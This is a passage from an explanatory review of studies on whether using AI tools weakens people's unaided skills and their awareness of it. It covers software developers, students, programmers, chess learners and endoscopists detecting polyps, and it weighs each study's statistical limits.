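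Developers could make this error without thinking too highly of themselves. Suppose a developer correctly remembers that a task took 119 minutes with AI and believes that AI saved 20%. They must then think it would have taken about 149 minutes alone, when the trial suggests 100, so they underrate their unaided speed. Another developer might know their unaided speed but remember the work with AI as quicker than it was. The trial doesn't show which mistake the developers made, because after the study the researchers asked only how much difference AI had made.

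### How long AI takes and how often people use it

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues compared predicted and actual times separately for work with AI and work alone. Their tasks were much simpler than the developers', such as summarising a short text or writing a thank-you message. People predicted a task would take 99 seconds alone and 43 seconds with AI. It actually took 94 seconds alone and 86 with AI. They expected to save 56 seconds but saved only about 7, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, partly because they had to write a prompt.

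People thus estimated their speed accurately when they worked alone but poorly when they worked with AI. This matches the logic study, where people overrated ChatGPT by at least as much as they overrated their own work with it. People did expect working alone to be harder than it was, which gives them a reason to hand over work they can still do.

People may also not realise how often they hand work to AI. They said they would use it on 33% of tasks, but a separate group used it on 47%. The difference was most striking on five simple tasks, where about 2% of people on average said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. One of these tasks was naming the colour that white and black make when mixed.

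Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They asked the first group how they would prefer to do each task, and people don't always do what they prefer. The second group had a chatbot right below the answer box, and the researchers counted even one message as AI use, including messages sent out of curiosity or to check an answer. They used separate groups because people who had just said they would work alone might have avoided the chatbot to be consistent. To show that individuals misjudge their own use, researchers would have to ask people how often they had used AI over the past month and compare the answers with a log.

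In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether experience corrects these mistakes. People did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose whether to use AI on two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer. The experiment covered only four short tasks, but it agrees with the METR trial, where much longer experience did little to correct the developers' belief.

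### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 others. In February 2026 it announced that it would change the design because the results had become unreliable. According to METR (2026), the main reason was that more developers were refusing to take part, since they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

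METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Time had also become harder to measure because some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running.

The new results are weak evidence of a speed-up. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were missing from the study.

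A reanalysis of the same data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps them. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers may be better at telling which tasks AI will speed up than at estimating by how much. Similarly, developers in the first trial were better at telling which tasks would take longer than at estimating how long they would take.

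Later estimates avoid the problem of missing tasks but depend on other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

A survey is easier to run but relies on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more *value* they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR could look at the public work of two of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains in value, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own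 staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the first trial made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

The developers' refusals to work without AI don't show that they had lost skill, because someone whose skill is intact may still not want to spend 20 hours on a job that takes 2 with AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who usually use AI may still be able to work without it, but they can't be sure how well until they try. Because of such refusals, a voluntary test of unaided skill would probably miss many of the heaviest AI users, who have had the least recent practice. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and paying people for an hour or two without AI might also persuade more of these users to take a skill test.

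## Students and programmers tested after the AI is removed

METR struggled to find developers who would do half their work without AI. Researchers who study learning can take AI away more easily, because lessons often end with a test anyway. They can let people practise with AI and then test them without it.

Most participants in these experiments were learning something new or refreshing something from school. Low scores therefore mostly show that they failed to acquire a skill, not that they lost one, and the experiments cannot measure an awareness gap. But some researchers asked participants how much they had learned or how well they had done, so they could compare the answers with test results.

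### A maths exam after practice with a chatbot

The best-known of these experiments took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. *PNAS* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

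The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others had an open chatbot, built on GPT-4, that gave the answer if they asked for it. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model. It was given the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

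| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.)

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in the textbook group. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so its much higher practice scores were almost useless for judging what its students could do alone.

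The open chatbot was also wrong about half the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from students. Its errors lowered students' practice scores but seem to have had little effect on their exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot instead of solving the exercises themselves.

### Whether the students noticed

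After each exam the students answered five survey questions. One asked, "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?", with five possible answers from "Nothing at all" to "A great deal". Another asked, "How well do you think you performed in this quiz?", with five possible answers from "Very Poorly" to "Excellent". The other three asked how long the exam had taken, how useful the practice had been, and how many minutes of exam time the students would give up to have the AI's help.

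| Question | Open chatbot, compared with textbook | Guided tutor, compared with textbook |
|---|---|---|
| How much they learned | No clear difference (−0.08) | No clear difference (+0.07) |
| How well they did on the exam | No clear difference (−0.02) | Higher (+0.13) |
| How useful the practice was | No clear difference (+0.11) | Higher (+0.27) |
| How long the exam took | No clear difference | About 1 minute longer |
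| Exam time they would trade for AI | 2.2 minutes more | 3.7 minutes more |

The first three rows are in standard deviations on a continuous scale of opinion. The researchers' statistical model assumes that the five answers reflect positions on this scale.

Students who had used the open chatbot did worse than the textbook group but did not report doing worse, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group when they had not. Bastani and colleagues call the students' perceptions overly optimistic. This is some of the most direct evidence that people misjudge how AI has affected their unaided performance.

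The evidence about the open-chatbot group is weaker than it looks, because the survey may have been too imprecise to detect that the students had noticed. Students with better grades from the year before did better on the exam and also rated their performance higher, by about 0.19 standard deviations for every 10 points of exam score. At that rate, students who fully noticed a loss of 5.4 points would have lowered their ratings by about 0.10. The estimated change was −0.02, but the plausible range runs from −0.17 to +0.13. The students may have noticed nothing, or they may have noticed the whole loss. (They also knew their earlier grades, which probably influenced their ratings directly. If so, the expected drop is smaller than 0.10 and even harder to detect.)

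The answer options make this worse. Three of the five were "Above Average", "Average" and "Below Average", and everyone in a class had practised the same way. A student who compared themselves with their classmates could correctly answer "Average" even if the chatbot had made the whole class do worse.

The tutor group's mistake is clearer because its ratings rose while its exam scores did not. These students had just done very well in practice and may have used that as a guide to the exam. But the published figures make this result look more certain than it is, because the researchers assigned whole classes to groups and then analyzed students in the same class as if they were independent.

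Even a student who knew their exact exam score would not have known how AI had affected it, because they never found out what they would have scored after practising from the textbook. The developers in METR's study had the same difficulty judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Working programmers also learned less when they had AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

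After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library as fast as they could. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding how the library works.

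The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for AI users, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned more by fixing those errors.

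Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
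| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as those without AI. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose how to use the AI, the better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

In a survey after the quiz, people rated how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. AI users gave lower ratings than the others, and they had in fact learned less. But they had just taken a 14-question quiz on the library, and may have realised how little they knew when they couldn't answer some of the questions. The researchers would have had to ask before the quiz to find out whether people had noticed while they were working. The two groups also found the quiz about equally hard, although the AI users did much worse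 on it, so the AI users may not have realised how badly they had done.

Nine of the AI users left comments, and five of them said they had paid too little attention or still did not understand the library well. One said the assistant had made them "lazy" and that they had read the introduction less closely than they otherwise would have. Another thought they had a good overview but "still a lot of gaps". A third had wanted to understand Trio better but held back because of the time limit, and was surprised to have learned nothing deeper about one of its basic functions. This person seems to have known during the task that they were putting speed ahead of understanding, but realized only later how much they had missed. People who leave comments may be unusually reflective, so the share who felt this way could be lower among those who did not comment.

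### Ten minutes of AI

Much shorter use can also lower people's scores right afterwards. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some could use a chatbot that already had the correct answers, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

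| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak solvers from the group without AI but kept weak solvers who got their answers from the chatbot. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test at the start, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

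Cheating could also have distorted these results. In early versions of the programming experiment, which recruited online workers through a different website, Shen and Tamkin found that 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI or a calculator, but people took part at home. If the group without AI cheated more often than the group that had just lost the chatbot, cheating would account for some of the gap between them.

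Adults learned fractions at school, so these experiments come closer to testing an established skill than the ones on new maths topics or an unfamiliar library. Still, ten minutes is very little time for a skill to decay. The people who worked alone were probably refreshing an old skill, while many of those with the chatbot were not. In the second experiment, people without AI solved about the same share of problems at the end as at the start, although the later problems were harder on average. The share solved fell by 11 percentage points among people who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers, and rose by 5 points among those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between these two groups may explain part of the gap.

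Liu and colleagues asked people only how they had used the chatbot, not how well they thought they had done or how well they could do alone. In the second experiment, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. Some of these reports can be checked. Of the 37 people who said they had not used it, 31 had sent it no messages. People can apparently remember quite well whether they used AI a few minutes ago, though this is much easier than estimating how often they used it over the past year.

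The skipped problems don't clearly show that people had noticed a change in themselves. People may have skipped a problem because they realised they couldn't solve it, or because they could solve it but found it too much bother now that they were used to getting answers in seconds. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat skipping as a loss of persistence. Skipping does not account for the whole gap between the groups, however. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, while the others solved about 83%. To find out why people skipped, the researchers could have shown them each problem and asked how likely they were to solve it before letting them skip.

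### Chess students who knew they relied on AI too much

Learners sometimes recognise that AI is hindering their learning. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers, describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. All of them got tips from an AI at key moments in their training games. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button to ask for help whenever they wanted.

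The students with the button played better during training but improved by only 30% over the programme, compared with 64% for the others. They also completed 24% fewer training games. In surveys after the programme, many said pressing the button reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. Yet their use of it had risen from about 5 requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

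The article concludes that the students were fully aware of relying on AI too much and increased their use anyway. But the surveys came at the end, so they cannot show whether students knew this while their use was increasing or realised it only in week 12.

Students can also know that they ask for too much help without knowing how much this reduces their improvement. The students with the button improved by 30%, which probably felt like success, and they could not see that they might have improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge does not report whether anyone asked them to estimate how much improvement they had missed.

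Even if the students did know early on, knowing may not have changed what they did, because asking for help improves the current game at once, while the practice it replaces would improve their play only weeks later. Each request also matters little by itself, so a student who is stuck can reasonably decide that one more hint will do no harm, and can make that decision eleven times per game.

They may also not have known which requests to give up. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests on very easy or very hard problems made little difference. A student who knows only that they ask for help too often would have to work out which problems they could have solved alone, and people tend to make that kind of judgement badly.

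Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they turn to AI again. Yu and colleagues found that people who had started with AI were more likely to choose it for the next tasks, which is consistent with this idea, but neither study followed people long enough to show reliance building up in this way.

Some people accept the loss of skill. The programmer who wanted to understand Trio but had only 35 minutes was following instructions to work quickly. Many of the developers in METR's study preferred using AI to spending far longer on a task. Employees who are rewarded for finished work may use AI for everything even if they understand exactly what it is doing to their skills.

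The more motivated chess students, who had spent more hours a week on chess before the programme, lost less from having the button, but they still lost something. Skill didn't protect students, and advanced players came to rely on the button as beginners did. An employer therefore can't assume that senior staff will limit their own use of AI, or that staff who admit to relying on it too much will cut back.

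### Changing behaviour without better self-knowledge

The fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues had nearly the opposite result. Its participants changed how they used AI but did not become measurably better at judging themselves. The chatbot gave general guidance by default and a complete answer only if someone asked for it. The researchers tried to discourage requests for complete answers with messages about participants' use of AI and with points for using less of it. Participants who had the chatbot got one of these, both or neither, and another group practised without AI.

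The messages described people's requests for help and what these meant for their skills, and prompted them to think about their understanding in the problems ahead. Under the points system, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

The messages reduced requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved results on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an event change, and the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, someone who would normally ask for the complete answer to half of the problems would instead ask for about 32%, and someone who would normally solve 60% of the test problems would solve about 69%. Maier and colleagues found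 no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

People's predictions of their scores did not measurably improve, so the evidence favours a change in behaviour over an improvement in self-knowledge. People can ask for fewer answers after a reminder without knowing any better what they can do alone.

People may still have learned from the messages how they were working, even if they didn't learn how good they were. Someone who hadn't realised they always asked for the full answer would find out from the first message. Researchers could test this by comparing people's own counts of their requests with the chat log. They would also have to test the parts of the message separately, because the advice about skills or the prompt to reflect could have produced the effect without the figures on past use.

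The chess students might have benefited from such messages. They seem to have known in general that they relied on AI too much, but nothing reminded them when they were about to press the button. Maier and colleagues' participants got a reminder just before the next problem, but they practised fractions in a single session. People who see the same message every day for 12 weeks may stop reading it.

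### When people learn with AI and keep what they learned

AI does not always leave people less able to work alone. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found a clear benefit from using AI in university teaching. They studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly on applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and decision-making. They randomly chose which classes would introduce AI tools immediately and which would wait a term. The instructors designed the tools, which included tutors, simulated business meetings and practice exams.

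The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students, with a wide plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59, and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer. This requirement keeps the practice that the open chatbot in Turkey let students skip. It also shows students what they can do without help, much as writing down an answer before searching did in Ward's experiment.

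In an anonymous survey, 2,019 students in the AI classes rated the statement "I learned a lot in this course" 3.97 out of 5 on average. Only the AI classes received the survey, so there are no ratings from the other classes for comparison. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers also could not compare a student's answer with their exam score.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary course evaluations between the two sets of classes and found no clear difference in satisfaction. This suggests that students can learn more without liking a course any better, and that a university relying on evaluations could have missed the benefit. But satisfaction is only loosely related to how much people think they have learned, so the result doesn't show that the students failed to notice their progress.

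Workers can also learn from AI while they do their jobs. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues with an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, which they could use, change or ignore.

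Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without a technical background could do data-science tasks with AI but did not keep the ability when they lost access. They had not lost a skill either, since they had never been able to do such tasks alone. But a consultant who remembers only the finished analyses could easily believe they had learned data science.

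## Endoscopists who used AI to find polyps

Experienced endoscopists have an established skill to lose, unlike most of the students and programmers in those experiments. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the large bowel, then looks for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining, while drawing the camera back out. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

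AI systems can now draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp in the live video from a colonoscopy. Clinics can switch the box off, and many already record detection rates. Colonoscopy is therefore one of the few kinds of medical work in which researchers have compared doctors' unaided results from before and after they used AI.

### A lower detection rate in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) reports the best-known comparison. It is the one study that *Augmentation or erosion?* counted as direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. The researchers used records from four Polish centres in a trial of AI. The centres installed the system in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done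 without AI in about the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. It fell at all four centres.

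In both periods, the endoscopists found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. Any loss of skill may therefore have mostly affected the detection of small growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare to be certain of this.

Romańczyk's theory about the cause is that "we are subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out," as he says in Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025). But he told Science in Poland that the team doesn't know whether doctors see less without AI or examine the bowel differently.

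### Other explanations for the fall

The centres randomly chose which days to use AI, but they could not randomise whether patients came before or after it was installed, so anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the detection rate.

The patients did change, with the share of men rising from 38% to 45% and the median age falling from 62 to 59. The drop in age should have lowered the detection rate, since the endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the rate, but age matters more than sex. The researchers adjusted for both factors, and the fall remained (odds ratio 0.69, plausible range 0.53 to 0.89). But they sorted patients only into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over, so the adjustment would have missed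 a shift from patients in their seventies to patients in their sixties. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check this explanation.

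The results with AI give some support to these explanations. In the second period, endoscopists who had AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has raised the rate by about 8 points on average. If the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushed, the rates with and without AI would both have been lower than expected. Deskilling could also lower both, if doctors who had grown less attentive missed polyps even with the AI's box on the screen.

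Chance probably explains why some centres seemed to lose more than others. The largest fall, 12 points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%. A centre's rate tends to drop after an unusually good few months, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. But this can't easily explain the overall fall, because the centres were included for taking part in the trial, not for having high rates.

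Johan Hulleman, who studies how people rely on AI, told Michigan Public that three months seemed too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors also kept practising without AI. They did 648 colonoscopies that way in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. The pilots who forgot procedures after four months had not flown at all in that time. The fall in Poland is therefore unlikely to have been caused by skills decaying through lack of use.

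A change in habits is more plausible. In an experiment Hulleman helped to run, non-experts searched mammograms less well when they knew they could call on an AI system. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter to the *Lancet* journal, take this to mean that endoscopists were looking for the AI's markings instead of polyps. If they kept doing so on days without AI, they would find fewer adenomas even though they could still recognise one just as well.

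In another letter to the journal, under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their attention in useful ways. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel. This could be a sensible way to work with AI, but it would be dangerous when the AI is unavailable.

Lost habits and lost ability would also look different in a test. An endoscopist who knows they are being assessed will probably watch the screen closely. They could then do well despite finding fewer adenomas on ordinary days, and both they and the examiner might conclude that nothing had changed.

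In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### No clear change in Norway

Yuichi Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had each done between 100 and 1,000.

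The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as the Norwegian quality registry does, rather than the adenoma detection rate. Counting polyps by size doesn't require a laboratory to confirm their type, but it depends on the endoscopist's own size estimates.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
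|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After the researchers removed it, neither group's rate differed from its starting level by more than chance could explain.

Some endoscopists could still have lost some skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that range runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A 5-point fall would mean finding polyps in nearly a fifth fewer patients. With about 1,050 colonoscopies in each phase, the trial had a nearly 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall like the one in Poland,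 but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. Its rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All three had started with below-average rates, so the group's rate would have risen even if nobody had improved. When the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the rise almost vanished (odds ratio 1.03, plausible range 0.79 to 1.34). This adjustment did not allow for changes in the patients. Patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which endoscopists found fewer polyps. Both changes would tend to raise the rate and could have hidden a small loss.

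These endoscopists were also still learning. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and one might have expected the endoscopists to improve in that time. If AI had slowed their learning, an unchanged rate could hide the harm. To find out, the researchers would have needed a similar group that never used AI.

### Three years of colonoscopies in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then tracked detection with a running total that rises or falls as results are above or below a target.

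Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced later did better without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no clear change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, *Endoscopy*, calls this a reassuring signal, but notes that the study covered one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, since everyone in that study was highly experienced.

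Three years is long enough for a slow loss to appear, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that it is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If the better endoscopists would have improved even more without AI, Okumura and colleagues' analysis would not show it.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data, suggesting that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the patients they examined without AI.

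Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few invasive cancers, 16 in the AI group and 31 in the other. They think doctors would rarely need AI to see these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across. They suspect that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

Some of the percentages in this exchange may also mislead. The reply gives the rate of high-grade adenomas, those with the most abnormal cells, as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without. But there were 72 of these adenomas with AI and 79 without, which would be 3.1% and 3.4% of the patients. The published percentages may instead be shares of all the adenomas found. If so, AI could lower the percentage just by helping doctors find more small adenomas, without causing them to miss any serious ones. This wouldn't explain the difference in the number of cancers.

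The dispute is about how well doctors perform while using AI. Even if Henry and East are right, that would not show the doctors had become worse at working alone.

### Why the studies may disagree

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear might fade within weeks of stopping. But timing can't explain why the Japanese result also differs from the Polish one, because the Japanese endoscopists also kept switching between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection held up.

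The Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied less on AI. The experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Some found the AI's sound signal especially disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to an AI system have less reason to change how they search.

The different measures could matter too. The steady number of advanced adenomas suggests that the Polish doctors mainly missed very small ones. If so, the same loss in Norway would hardly have affected the count of polyps 5 mm or larger.

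Or the studies may not disagree much. The odds ratios of 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians are both imprecise. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a rate of 28% to about 24%, is within the plausible range of both studies.

A large and lasting loss of unaided skill seems unlikely on this evidence, at least after some months of AI use, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible.

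### Whether an endoscopist could have noticed

Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues report asking the endoscopists how good they thought they were without AI, and the abstract of Okumura's study mentions no such question. So even if the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, the study there can't show that the endoscopists were unaware of it.

Romańczyk told Michigan Public that the team was "quite surprised" by the result, and Romańczyk and Budzyń told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected the fall to be so large or so consistent. Romańczyk works at one of the four centres, so their surprise may hint that the change wasn't obvious to people there. But the result is an average across 19 doctors, and the researchers could have been surprised by it even if some of those doctors had noticed a decline in their own work.

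Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to monitor their own detection rates so that they can catch a change early. Whether this would work depends on how many patients a doctor sees. The endoscopists in Poland each did about 42 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 34 in the second. At the average rates, an endoscopist would have found adenomas in about 12 of the 42 patients and then in about 8 of the 34. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 10 of the 34, a difference of about two patients in three months.

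Luck alone easily produces a difference of that size. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two rates typically varies by chance, is

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 42 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 34) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points, while the fall was only 6. If every endoscopist's true rate had fallen by 6 points, more than a quarter of them would still have seen their own figures stay the same or improve. And if nobody's true rate had changed, more than a quarter would have seen a fall of 6 points or more. An endoscopist who looked up their own figures would have learned almost nothing about whether they had got worse.

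An endoscopist would need about 825 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace in the Polish study, that would take nearly five years before AI was introduced and about six years after. Busy endoscopists would reach that number sooner, since the study counted only some of their work, but their patients and equipment might also change in that time. With 42 colonoscopies before AI and 34 after, an endoscopist could reliably detect only a fall as large as one from 28% to about 5%.

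Even a few hundred colonoscopies may be too few to show whether an endoscopist's detection rate has changed. One of the experienced endoscopists in Norway found polyps in 78 of 216 patients before AI (36.1%) and in 74 of 260 after its removal (28.5%). This fall of 7.6 percentage points is larger than the one in Poland, yet it could be due to chance. So could another endoscopist's rise from 14.3% to 27.7%. The individual figures are too uncertain to support Pedersen and colleagues' description of three of the six experienced endoscopists as deskilled and three as upskilled. Hospitals can detect changes more reliably with charts that pool results across doctors or over longer periods.

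Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit results with and without AI separately. This would at least stop good assisted results from hiding poor unaided ones, but each count would include fewer colonoscopies, making a change in any one doctor's rate even harder to detect.

Endoscopists may find it hard to notice a loss of skill while they work, without looking at figures, because an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp, like a radiologist who overlooks a nodule, usually doesn't find out. The AI's box is little help because it appears during the search, so they can't know whether they would have spotted the polyp a second later.

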